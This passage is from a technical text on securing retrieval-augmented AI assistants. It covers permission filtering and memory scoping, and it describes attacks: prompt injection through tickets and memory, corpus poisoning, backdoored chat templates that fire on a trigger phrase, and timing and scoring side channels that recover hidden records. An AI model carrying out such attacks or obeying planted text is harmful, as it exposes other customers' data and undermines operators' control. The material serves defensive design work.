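The largest number in the support assistant's "Read" column was 40,000 chunks, although no customer owns more than 2,000 of them. The shared service account explains part of this gap. The rest arises because retrievers, whether they compare vectors, count shared keywords or do both, score chunks only on how well they match the question, regardless of who owns them. One customer's contract can easily be the closest match to another customer's question, especially if both bought the same product.

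Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They consider tenants, meaning customers or departments that share a system but must not see each other's data, whose documents sit in one collection D. Secure retrieval returns only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where q is the query, u the user, θ a relevance threshold and P the access policy. The second condition has nothing to do with the first, so better search does not help. An improved encoder finds the other customer's contract more reliably too.

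An instruction in the prompt cannot reliably stop the model from revealing forbidden chunks. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) therefore restricts the search itself to permitted chunks, and Arceo and Narsing require software to apply P before it assembles the prompt.

P should also be a fixed rule. *ARBITER* (2025) used AI to filter queries by the user's role and was 85% accurate. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, reports that a simple static filter did better in the same evaluation of 389 queries. The survey also cites a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74% of sensitive queries when users left out the project's name. Such error rates may be acceptable for ranking results, but they are far too high for the only barrier between two customers' data.

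### Whose permission applies

The designer must still decide whose rights P should check. Checking the signed-in user's rights works well when a customer uses the support assistant directly, because the customer's rights cover 2,000 chunks. But a support employee may see all 20 customers' documents, so checking the employee's rights lets retrieval read all 40,000 chunks again. If the employee opens the hostile ticket, its text can steer searches through every customer's documents, and each search passes the check.

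The missing limit is the task. If R(u) is the set of chunks the user may read and S(t) the set that task t needs, the assistant should search only

R(u) ∩ S(t).

For an employee handling a ticket from customer 7, this leaves 2,000 chunks. Both sets matter, because with S(t) alone, a trainee without access to customer 7's files could read them by opening one of its tickets. If customer 7 wrote the hostile text, most of those 2,000 chunks come from documents it could already read. The exceptions might be internal notes about the account, which a designer can leave out of S(t) for tasks that don't need them.

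The scope should come from something the ticket's text cannot change, such as the customer number that the ticketing system recorded at login. Surapani and colleagues warn that a scope derived from a plain-language description of the task can be too broad. A question such as "which customers reported this fault?" needs a wider scope, which the employee could approve for that one task.

Changing the scope between tasks is not enough if the old material stays in the prompt. Arceo and Narsing point out that earlier context often carries forward in a conversation without a new permission check. When the employee moves from customer 7 to customer 12, chunks about customer 7 could still be in the prompt while the model drafts the next reply. Starting each ticket with an empty context avoids this, provided that stored memory doesn't carry over between tickets either.

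The person asking may not be the only reader. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, a junior analyst asks an agent about the compensation budget in a shared channel. The system checks whether the chief financial officer may open the relevant files, finds that the answer is yes, and posts a reply that reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel. If A is everyone who will see the answer, the safe set is

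S(t) ∩ ⋂ R(a), taken over every a in A.

In a large channel this could be almost empty. The assistant might then do better to reply privately, using only the rights of the person who asked.

These limits don't keep hostile text out of the prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a document with a low classification, which many users may read, can still contain malicious instructions. The ticket is among customer 7's own 2,000 chunks, so it passes the check, but the check reduces how much data the ticket's instructions can collect.

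### Where the check runs

A system can filter out documents the user may not read either before or after the search. *RAG Authorization*, from the documentation of the open-source permission service OpenFGA, describes both methods. In post-filtering, the application fetches candidates from the index, checks whether the user may view each one, and passes only the permitted ones to the model. OpenFGA calls this the most common approach. In pre-filtering, the application obtains the list of documents the user may read and then searches within it.

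Sending a long list of document names with every query is clumsy, so many systems express the permission as a condition on labels. Thoughtworks' *Role-based contextual isolation in RAG* (2026) describes a system that tags every chunk with permissions at indexing time, and a retrieval engine that matches those tags against the user's authenticated identity. A policy engine can also generate the condition. It evaluates the policy using the available facts about the user and the task, and the part that still depends on the document, called the residual, becomes the search filter. For the employee working on customer 7's ticket, the residual might be "customer = 7 and class ≠ internal note".

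Row-level security moves the access filter into the database, which adds it to every query on a protected table. If a developer forgets the filter in one of the assistant's search functions, no data leaks. The database must be able to identify the user behind each request, perhaps from a delegated token, and the connection must not use an exempt account like the one in the Supabase demonstration. Separate indexes go further by giving each customer its own collection, which the host selects before the search starts.

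| Design | How forbidden text could still get out | Recall (share of the best permitted chunks found) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-filtering | The filter fails after the store has already returned the chunk | Falls as the user's share of the collection shrinks | A permission check for each candidate, and larger searches |
| Filter inside the search engine | A chunk has the wrong label, or a query omits the filter | Full if the engine filters during the search | Relabelling chunks when permissions change |
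| Row-level security | The rule is wrong, the account is exempt, or response times reveal hidden rows | Full if the database filters during the search | Slower queries under some rules, and a user identity on every request |
| Separate indexes | Software puts a document in the wrong index or searches the wrong one | Full within one index, but a search cannot cross indexes | More indexes to run, and copies of shared documents |

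*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks separate collections as the strongest isolation and post-filtering as the weakest, because a post-filter runs only after the store has returned the unauthorised chunk. It considers label filters adequate for regulated data if the organisation also protects the integrity of the labels. In its running example, an insurance officer may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. The system enforces this with label filters backed by a post-filter, and keeps the most restricted class in a separate collection.

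Separate collections need more storage only when documents belong to several groups. The support assistant's 20 indexes would hold the same 40,000 chunks as before, plus copies of any manuals that all customers share (or one extra index for those manuals). Tenants can still share the model, since Arceo and Narsing isolate what enters the prompt and let all tenants use the same model servers. Separate collections would suit a company poorly if each document had its own list of readers, because the company could need thousands of tiny indexes.

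A good argument for post-filtering is that it checks current permissions. A label is a copy of a permission made at indexing time, and it stays in force until someone updates it. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to distrust this kind of reused check. In a conference talk, Corkrean (2026) recommends testing each candidate against a live permission service that uses relationships, such as who belongs to the team that owns a file. The application checks candidates in bulk and can stop once it has enough. Corkrean also recommends a coarse pre-filter by organisation wherever that is easy.

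The two methods suit different permissions. The customer that owns a chunk almost never changes, so a label or a separate index can safely record it. The employees assigned to that customer may change during the day, and a live check can catch a noon reassignment that an overnight relabelling job would miss. If the system filters by customer first, most of the remaining chunks should pass the live check, so searches should rarely return too few results.

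### How much post-filtering loses

The cost of relying on a post-filter alone is easy to estimate. Suppose the support assistant needs five chunks and fetches 25 candidates to allow for rejections. A single customer owns 5% of the collection. If relevance and permission are independent, the average number of usable results is

25 × 0.05 = 1.25.

In about 28% of searches (0.95²⁵), none of the 25 candidates is usable, and fewer than 1% of searches yield all five. The assistant would have to fetch 100 candidates to average five usable ones.

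Independence is an assumption, and the actual loss could be smaller or larger. It will be smaller if customers describe their products in their own vocabulary, because their questions will tend to match their own documents. It could be larger if one customer, by accident or on purpose, filled the 25 places in everyone else's searches by uploading hundreds of pages that resemble common support questions. The only visible symptom would be that the assistant often failed to find the answer.

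Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a search extension that cannot apply permission labels while searching. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed and calculated Recall@5, the share of the five chunks the user should have received that the search delivered.

| Chunks in the collection | Recall@5 with post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
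| 50,000 | 0.002 |

From 1,000 chunks upward, these numbers fit the calculation above for a user who can read about 20 chunks while other tenants keep adding documents. At 1,000 chunks, that user's share is 2%, so 25 candidates contain half a usable chunk on average, a tenth of the five needed. On this reading, recall falls because the user's share shrinks, and a larger index would not reduce it if the share stayed the same. The support assistant, at a 5% share, would have a recall of about 0.25, which would halve if the company doubled its customers to 40.

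Engines that filter during the search kept Recall@5 at 1.000 at every size. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend engines such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus for production. The post-filter never took more than 3 milliseconds, so a team that monitored only speed would not notice the problem.

### Testing retrieval with and without a gate

For their main experiment, on leakage, Arceo and Narsing invented three tenants, in finance, engineering and law, with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They ran retrieval with and without a gate, a check that compares the user's attributes, such as team or project, with those of the data. They also ran the loop of model calls and tool calls either on the server or in the client, the program on the user's side. They tested each of the four combinations with 300 legitimate queries, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user asking for engineering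 documents) and 90 prompt injection probes.

| Where the loop runs | Gate | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one unauthorised chunk. The injection probes used tactics such as impersonating a privileged role or claiming to be debugging the system, yet without a gate they leaked less often than plain questions did. Arceo and Narsing attribute the injection probes' leaks to ordinary relevance ranking. With the gate, the store did not return another tenant's chunks however the attacker phrased the request.

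The client loop appeared as safe as the server loop in this test, where clients called the gated search as intended. A compromised client could call an ungated search instead, which would restore the leakage shown in the first row. If the loop runs on the server, the user controls the question but not how the search runs. In this test, the server loop added about 3 seconds to each answer, and at high load the client loop handled roughly twice as many queries as the server loop.

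The gate itself added about 19 milliseconds. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 of those, looking up the tenant's store took 5 and evaluating the policy took less than 1. Generating an answer took 3 to 7 seconds through a commercial service and about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware, so few users would notice the added delay.

The zero leak counts for gated search assume that the login system maps each user to the right tenant, nobody alters a document's ownership label after ingestion, and the search engine applies filters correctly. A corpus of 300 invented documents barely tests these assumptions, and a few hundred probes without a leak cannot rule out a rare failure. The experiment is much better evidence that ungated search leaks almost every time than that a particular company's gate will never leak.

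Liu and colleagues also report that systems which retrieve first and filter afterwards expose unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. They take the figure from a 2026 paper by Namboothiri, who argues that authorisation should define which chunks a search can consider. In their survey's appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the 86.1% as a "structural leak rate" that counts unauthorised chunks retrieved. It would therefore include chunks that the filter discarded before the model or the user saw them.

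The appendix lists lower rates for leaked answers, 41.3% and 29.5%, based on keyword matching. An effective filter applied before prompt assembly should have brought those rates close to zero, so forbidden chunks probably did reach the model in that baseline. The 86.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often post-filtering shows users forbidden text, though it does indicate how often the filter is the only thing preventing a leak.

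### What hidden records can still reveal

Liu and colleagues conclude that moving the check into the database engine eliminates leakage between tenants in retrieval. They cite Arceo and Narsing, as well as a test in which row-level security cut the number of queries that leaked from two in 1,000 to none. These tests look for forbidden content in the results. Arceo and Narsing explicitly exclude side channels, in which an attacker learns something from how a system behaves, such as its response time.

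*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows how much a database can reveal when it applies access rules after running a query. If the database filters first, the query touches only permitted records. Many databases post-filter for speed, running the query over everything and then removing what the user may not see. Both methods usually return the same records, but with post-filtering, hidden records can affect the response time or the relevance scores. Even an engine with built-in access rules may post-filter internally.

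PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can work in either order. Its row-level security normally applies the policy first, because an error message from a query that touched hidden rows could reveal their contents. That often prevents the database from using an index, a sorted structure that makes lookups fast. PostgreSQL therefore exempts operators that cannot reveal anything through visible side effects, including "equals" and "less than", and may run those before the policy. The total time is then roughly

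time(Q, T) + time(P, Q(T)),

where T is the full table and Q(T) the rows that match before the policy removes any. If a hidden row matches, the database has to check the policy on it, and the empty answer comes back slightly later than it would if nothing had matched.

Earlier researchers had used that delay to test one guessed value at a time, whereas Espiritu and Cash tested ranges. An attacker can ask whether any hidden value lies in the lower half of the possible range, then keep halving whichever part contains one. About 30 correct answers identify one value among a billion. The attacker can then combine conditions on several columns to learn which values belong to the same record.

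One test of the attack used a mock hospital database with a million patients and a doctor's account that could read the records of only one clinic. The attack recovered 99.99% of the social security numbers in about two and a half hours. Starting from the values in a sample of 100,000 patients, it correctly matched every number with its age and postcode in a little over an hour. Disk encryption made no difference. The signal was weaker when the policy took little computation to evaluate, and a single measurement on an idle server was right only about 73% of the time.

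Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two popular text search engines, leak through their scores. Their standard ranking formula gives rare words more weight, using

idf = log(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)),

where N is the number of documents and df the number that contain the word. Both counts include documents that the user cannot see. In a collection of 40,000, a word that appears only in the attacker's own document has a weight of about 10.19. If one hidden document contains it too, the weight drops to about 9.68, and the attacker can see the change in the score of their own document.

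That again tests only one guessed word. Espiritu and Cash extended it with autocomplete queries, whose scores reveal whether any hidden word begins with certain letters, so an attacker can spell out unknown words one letter at a time. If the engine also indexes short phrases for search-as-you-type, the attacker can recover them and join overlapping ones into approximate passages. In their tests on up to 1,000 documents, the method recovered the indexed phrases exactly.

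So both sets of results hold. A gate can stop the search from returning another tenant's text while the engine still gives away facts about it. The exposure depends on the design and on what users can do with it:

- In PostgreSQL, the risk is greatest when users can run equality, range or combined conditions on indexed columns and time the responses.
- In Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, the attacker needs to add documents, run keyword or autocomplete searches, and see the scores.
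- If an application stands between users and the database, the attacker can exploit only the kinds of query that the application issues.

For PostgreSQL, Espiritu and Cash offer a fix that suits the support assistant. The designer puts the customer number first in every index and writes the policy as a plain condition that the database's query planner can read. The search then reads only that customer's section of the index. With both changes, the timing test was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With either change alone, it was still right every time. The fix does not work for policies that depend on complex logic for each row, and it slows queries that legitimately cover all customers. Designers can check the order of operations with PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which shows how the database will run a query.

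A separate index for each customer should stop relevance scores from leaking information about other customers' documents, because the word counts behind the scores would then come from that customer's documents alone. Hiding the scores would help less, since the order of results might still reveal some of that information.

Espiritu and Cash call post-filtering "a fundamentally flawed approach" for databases that support such rich queries. This criticism is fair for a database that untrusted users can query directly, but a RAG system may expose much less. They did not test vector search, in which the similarity between a question and a chunk normally does not depend on other chunks. The scoring channel should therefore matter mainly for hybrid search, which adds keyword scores to vector similarity. An attacker who can only plant hostile text in a ticket would also have difficulty using the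 timing channel, because the model does not normally see how long a search took and can make only 20 calls a session. The greater danger is a customer, or a compromised application, with direct access to the search service. Limiting the query rate would slow an attacker who is copying a whole table, but finding one particular record takes comparatively few queries.

### Permissions inside the vectors

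A designer could also try to build permissions into the embeddings, the vectors that the encoder produces, so that forbidden chunks end up far from the user's question. The support assistant could add 20 coordinates to every vector, one per customer, with the value λ in the owner's coordinate and zero in the others. It would extend each question's vector in the same way for the customer concerned. The squared distance between question q and chunk d would remain

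‖q − d‖²

for that customer's own chunks and become

‖q − d‖² + 2λ²

for everyone else's. A large enough λ puts the customer's own chunks first. But a search for the nearest five returns five chunks however distant they are, so a new customer with three chunks would also get two of somebody else's. A cut-off on distance would prevent that, but it would simply be a filter that is harder to inspect than a label. Such vectors could still be useful for speeding up a search that has a proper permission check behind it.

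The vectors also need protection. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a trained decoder reconstructed text from unprotected vectors with a score of 83 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording that runs from 0 to 100. Encrypting the vectors in a way that still allowed searching cut the score to 12. An account that can export raw vectors should therefore count as able to read the documents. Deleting a document may not end that access, because some indexes only mark its vectors as deleted and keep them in recoverable form until the next rebuild.

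## Limiting who may write to the corpus and to memory

Limits on reading reduce what a hostile ticket can collect in one session, but text written to the index or memory can reappear in later sessions, including other users'. Those later sessions account for €5 million of the €5.1 million worst-case refund total.

An attacker can plant text in an agent's memory without having write permission. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. After each session, software saved material to memory and added relevant entries to later prompts. The researchers inserted hostile text into just one tool result in the first session. Across five memory systems, that text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. When another model had refined the wording for each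 memory system, the range was 30% to 71%.

One of their examples is an email falsely stating that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

The session in which the text arrives can look harmless. With Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, the refined text succeeded in only 4% of the sessions where it arrived but in 9% of later tasks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) likewise found that agents which resist attacks within one interaction remain vulnerable to text that takes effect in a later one. A fuller memory weakens the attack more in some memory systems than in others. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack never worked with Letta but still reached a later task in 45%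 of runs with Memora.

### Corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning means planting documents so that a RAG system gives an answer the attacker has chosen. The planted text does not have to contain an instruction. A page stating that customers have 90 days to claim a refund works if the model repeats the claim, and a filter that looks for commands will not detect the page.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker can change a model's answers to chosen questions by adding very little text to the corpus. They planted five passages per target question among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the model gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the target questions. Their attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model. Each passage had to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to return it, and then lead the model to the wrong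 answer once it was in the prompt. A large collection gives little protection, because a planted passage competes only with passages on the same subject. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later presented an attack that needs only one passage per question.

The 2024 attack works much less well on a typical current system. Many pipelines now add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks by how well they answer the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that chunking and reranking together cut the attack's success against GPT-4o from 88% to 13%. Chunking broke up the planted text, and the reranker ranked passages that answered the question directly higher. But a new attack that the paper designed for such pipelines succeeded 92% of the time, and four published defences only reduced that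 to between 69% and 84%.

Filters that look for suspiciously similar passages have the same weakness. One such filter, TrustRAG, held the 2024 attack's success rate to about 2%. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Divide and Doubt*, 2026) raised it to 29% by writing each planted passage in a different style and using one of them to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. They used 100 questions per dataset and three open-weight models, so the exact rate may not carry over to a commercial system.

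Attackers choose the wording of what they plant, so they can adapt it to any filter that judges wording. They have much less control over which account delivers a document and what that account may do. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends defences that use provenance, the record of where a text came from. Few such defences exist so far. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 describe attacks that start by planting content, while only four of the 56 defence papers propose ways to protect the stored knowledge itself or trace bad answers back to it.

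### Separate identities for ingestion and answering

The support assistant can write to the index only because one service account does everything. Answering a question never requires that permission. The company could divide the account like this:

| Identity | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual importer | Approved manuals | The manuals collection |
| Ticket importer | Closed tickets and customer uploads | The outside collection of the customer concerned |
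| Answering service | Whatever the current user and task allow | No index or memory |
| Memory writer | The record of one finished session | Memory entries for that session's audience |
| Removal job, started by an administrator | Source labels | Deletions |

A hijacked answering session then has no credential that allows it to write to the index. The record-update tool still accepts any table name, but the database rejects the write if the model names the table that holds the index.

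Each source has its own importer because importers open files that outsiders wrote. An attacker who exploited a fault in the ticket importer's PDF reader would gain that importer's permissions, which do not include the manuals. Importers also do not need the refund or email tools.

The nightly job that indexes closed tickets would still copy into the corpus any note the assistant adds to a ticket, so the ticket importer should either skip such notes or store them as outside material. Changes to the shared manuals reach all 20 customers, so the company might also require a second employee to approve each one.

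### Labels that the text cannot change

At ingestion, the importer labels each chunk with an owner, a source and a trust level. For the hostile ticket, these might be "customer 7", the ticket number and "outside". The labels must come from the login record or the connection that delivered the file, because a hostile document can describe itself as official policy. Nobody edits a label afterwards; if one is wrong, an administrator deletes the chunk and the importer processes the document again, so the log records the correction.

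*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who led the survey of RAG defences) applies a strict version of this rule to agent memory. Ordinary code creates each source identifier from an immutable input record. A model may rewrite the content, but it never creates or alters the source and audience labels. The system suppresses or quarantines anything with incomplete provenance.

Showing the labels to the model does not enforce them. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) used prompts that marked each stored preference with the user it came from, and one set of prompts stated that other users' rules must not override the current user's. Models still wrote code that followed another user's naming convention.

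The labels are most useful for keeping outside material in its own collection. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes poisoning as realistic where sources are open or weakly governed and outsiders contribute documents, and a ticket archive fits that description. With separate collections, the host searches only the manuals for a question about refund policy, so no ticket can displace the real policy, however closely it matches the question. For a troubleshooting question, which may also need old tickets, the host could allow at most two outside passages out of five. This limit would hinder attacks that need several passages to agree, but not those that need only one.

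### Keeping memory to its audience

Memory cannot follow the same rule as the index, because its purpose is to carry material from one session to the next. In *MAFIA* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory pool. The attacker only asks questions, and the agent's saving step creates every poisoned record. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users, and that protective prompts worked inconsistently. Filters that inspect entries as they arrive do not solve this either, because *MemPoison* (2026) reports that they become much less effective against entries that are harmful only in combination or in a certain context.

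The safest choice is to delete memory when the session ends. If it has to last longer, the designer can restrict who can retrieve it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a search across users' pooled memory returned other users' entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the results each prevented this.

Strict division by user or session also loses legitimate memories. If Alice and Bob hear something in a group conversation, Bob should be able to ask about it later on his own. Liu therefore labels each entry with its audience, meaning everyone present when the system recorded it. An entry with audience A may enter a prompt only if

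V ⊆ A,

where V is everyone who is present now. Bob can recall what the group heard but not what Alice told the agent privately. If the system cannot establish who is present, it uses only public entries.

Summaries need a rule too, since they can mix sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026) puts the general principle as a requirement that a write to shared memory keep or narrow its scope and never silently widen it. In Liu's design, a summary d that cannot be split by audience gets

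Aud(d) = ⋂ Aud(s), taken over every source s.

If the support assistant summarised a conversation with customer 7 together with a staff-only note, only staff could retrieve the summary. An authorised person can give another audience access to a single entry, but that permission does not extend to anything derived from the entry.

### Testing audience-bound memory

Liu tested the design on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. The questions were about facts that the people present were entitled to see, while the memory also held up to eight similar facts about others. Two separately built versions, one with a flat store and one with a graph, checked the audience before ranking. Liu compared them with baselines that included unscoped search (which ignores audiences), a separate memory for each session, and a post-filter over 20 candidates. Recall@5 again measures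 how much of the permitted evidence the search delivered.

| Method | Contexts containing a forbidden item | Recall@5 with eight competing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unscoped search | 82% | 0.674 |
| Separate memory per session | 0% | 0.740 |
| Post-filter | 0% | 0.972 |
| Audience check before ranking (both versions) | 0% | 0.972 |

The two versions assembled 200,000 contexts without admitting a forbidden item. Before the experiment, Liu set the acceptable loss of recall at 0.05, equal to one extra complete miss in 20 questions. Both versions stayed within this margin against all four comparison methods. Their recall was far higher than that of unscoped search, because other people's facts no longer took up the five places.

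The post-filter did as well as the audience check, although Arceo and Narsing had found that post-filtering lost nearly everything in a large collection. The results differ because only eight facts were forbidden here, too few to fill a list of 20 candidates, while a large collection can hold enough of other tenants' documents to fill it. I would not take the post-filter's result here as support for relying on one in a busy shared memory.

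The zeros follow from the rule if the code is correct, so the experiment mainly checks the code. The 82% depends on how the generator mixed the conversations and is not an estimate of how often real systems leak. Liu used one answering model and one keyword-based ranker, and assumed that each person was identified correctly. If the system matched an email address to the wrong customer, the check would admit that customer's memories to the wrong conversation. Another planned test measured whether scoping reduces answers that attribute one person's fact to another. It was inconclusive because even unscoped search produced only seven such answers in nearly 10,000.

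The design also protects only confidentiality. A false memory from customer 7's ticket would stay out of customer 12's sessions but could reappear in any session with customer 7. The design still removes most of the damage in the worst-case count, because the attacker can no longer reach the other 19 customers through memory.

### Deletion and rollback by source

When a hostile document does get in, source labels let operators delete a narrow set of content, such as one ticket or everything customer 7 has uploaded since Monday. Restoring last week's backup would also remove the document, but it would undo every legitimate change made since then.

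Deleting the original poisoned memory may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it can save a record of what it did, which creates another poisoned entry. Yang and colleagues ran tests with refined text and A-MEM, a system of linked notes. In those tests, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile material retrieved some that the system had written or rewritten after the first session. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for contaminated material that passes through a summary and is then used again. A search for the original wording could miss this material.

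Each derived entry should therefore list every record that went into it. In Liu's design, deleting an item disables everything derived from it from the next model call onward, though the experiment did not test this. However, if an administrator deletes any one of the 40 chunks used to build a summary, the summary stops working until the system rebuilds it from the other 39.

Sometimes the first sign of hostile text is a wrong answer that doesn't reveal its source. Xu and colleagues describe RAG-Forensics, a method that traces a malicious output back to the passages responsible. Logging the identifiers of the chunks and memories behind every answer is a simpler way to prepare. Deleting the hostile text does not undo the refunds and emails that followed from it, but the same log would show which ones they were.

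### Hostile text from a permitted source

Write permissions do not stop customer 7 from filing a ticket or the importer from indexing it, because both are allowed to do so, and the ticket's "outside" label is accurate. If the assistant reads an open ticket, an email or a web page directly, the text reaches the prompt without passing through the index.

Write permissions also cannot stop an authorised author from adding a false statement. Zou and colleagues list insiders as one route into a private collection, and edited Wikipedia pages and fake websites as routes into public ones. Manuals change slowly enough for a second person to review each edit, and that person may catch a false refund period. Few companies could review every ticket, so the host has to treat ticket text as tainted even when write permissions have worked correctly.

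## Limiting who may change prompts, what counts as an instruction and what answers can send

Splitting the service account protects the support assistant's index, but the record-update tool can still write to the database that holds the 12 prompt templates. If a hostile ticket gets one of them changed, the attacker no longer needs retrieval, because the application will put the attacker's words at the top of every prompt built from that template, with the developer's authority.

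Limits on the generation plane therefore have to cover who may change a template, which text in a prompt counts as an instruction, and where a finished answer can send data.

### Who may change a template

An attacker may not need a hostile document to reach templates in a shared database. In March 2026 the security company CodeWall disclosed a flaw in Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its 43,000 employees. Lilli answers questions from more than 100,000 internal documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an automated attack program that started without a login and found public documentation for over 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli accepted requests from other software. Of these, 22 required no authentication. One endpoint saved users' searches to a database. Its code passed the search text safely as a parameter but pasted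 the field names directly into the SQL command, so a crafted field name could rewrite the command.

CodeWall got in through SQL injection rather than prompt injection. It says the same database path gave read and write access to 46.5 million chat messages and to Lilli's system prompts, so a single command could have changed the instructions behind every later answer. CodeWall also counted 95 exposed prompt and model configurations but does not report changing any of them.

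CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its post ends with an invitation to prospective customers. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey investigated with an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, notes that both accounts could be true, because CodeWall emphasises what its program could reach and McKinsey addresses what anyone accessed. Kiledjian also disputes CodeWall's claim that changing a prompt leaves no trace in the logs, because a database with audit logging might record the edit.

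For a designer, the shared write path matters more than the size of the breach, and CodeWall is the only first-hand source for that path. Its founder told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication, which makes a basic error about the location of the prompts less likely. The founder also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. A team that keeps prompts in its application database is relying on all code with access to that database being free of similar bugs.

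A safer approach is to handle templates like program code. For the support assistant, the process could be:

1. An employee proposes a change in a version-controlled repository, and a second employee reviews it.
2. The build system packages the approved templates, computes a digest, or hash, for each one, and signs the list of hashes.
3. The answering service receives the package as read-only files. Its account cannot write to those files or to the repository.
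4. Whenever the service loads a template, it recomputes the hash and refuses to run if the result differs from the signed list.
5. The service logs the template version with every answer.

The read-only files stop a hijacked session from editing a template, and the review may catch a mistake or a change made with a stolen login. The hash detects edits to the files after the build, but only if the attacker cannot also replace the expected value. A hash stored in the same database table as the template would be useless, because whoever rewrites the template could also rewrite the hash. If a bad change gets through, the log shows which answers it affected, and the repository holds the previous version.

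Model settings need the same treatment, because switching to a weaker model or turning off a filter can do as much harm as adding a sentence to the prompt. The main drawback is that support managers who used to fix a prompt on an admin page now have to wait for a review. Settings chosen from a short list, such as the language or tone of replies, can stay in the database. A free-text setting that a customer controls is tainted text, so it should never go into the system prompt.

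None of this keeps templates secret, because the model reads and can repeat them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a test in which the system prompt contained an access code and a rule against revealing it. A user asked for pseudocode of the system's instructions. The model's reasoning mentioned the rule, but its answer still included the access code. Templates should therefore not contain passwords, customer names or refund limits that staff want to keep confidential.

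Companies that run open-weight models also need to protect the chat template, a small program that comes with the model and turns a list of messages into one token sequence on every call. It is often written in the template language Jinja2. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can alter this program in a legitimate model, leave the weights unchanged and redistribute the file. The altered template adds hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes similar insertions in front of the system prompt or the user's message, where the user does not see them. Because a check of the weights alone would miss these changes, the signed list should include the chat template, and someone should compare it with the original publisher's copy before the first signature.

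### Roles and slots

Even a protected template has placeholders for the customer's question and the retrieved chunks. What the model does with the text inserted there depends partly on the role the host assigns to that text.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the order that OpenAI trains its models to follow. System messages from the model's provider come first, then developer messages from whoever built the application, then the user's messages, then tool results. They define the order by starting with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and working down the ranks. If C_i is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, then

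B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that intersection is not empty, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise.

Suppose the support assistant's developer message restricts replies to customer 7's products, and customer 7 asks for a reply in French. The model can follow both instructions, so it should. If a ticket demands a list of other customers, the model can't comply without breaking the developer's restriction, so it should ignore the demand.

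The formula has a gap that matters for retrieval, because an instruction from a low rank counts whenever it is compatible with those above it. If a chunk contains an instruction to end the reply with a certain link, and no higher message forbids links, the instruction counts. Kariyappa and Suh close the gap by also treating an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the higher-ranked parties authorised. A developer can write the same rule into the template by stating that text in the retrieval slot has no authority to request anything.

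Even then, whether text is an instruction or data depends on the task. In one of their examples, an outsider's email asks when a company's next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user wants the assistant to reply to new emails, the question becomes a request to act on, and it conflicts with the system prompt's rule against sharing project details. A label assigned to the email in advance therefore couldn't be correct for both tasks.

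The host can control where retrieved text goes, and should put it at one fixed position, in the least-privileged role available, and never in a system or developer message. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that untrusted text in a developer message gives attackers the highest degree of control, and advises developers to pass untrusted inputs through user messages. For a retrieved chunk, a tool result is usually better, because a user message carries the customer's own authority.

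He, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Context Gets Root* that one of OpenAI's interfaces has a separate message type for tool results, while Anthropic's puts them in marked blocks inside user messages. If a developer pastes a chunk into an Anthropic user message as ordinary text, the marking is lost, so the chunk has the user's rank.

### Text that runs as template code

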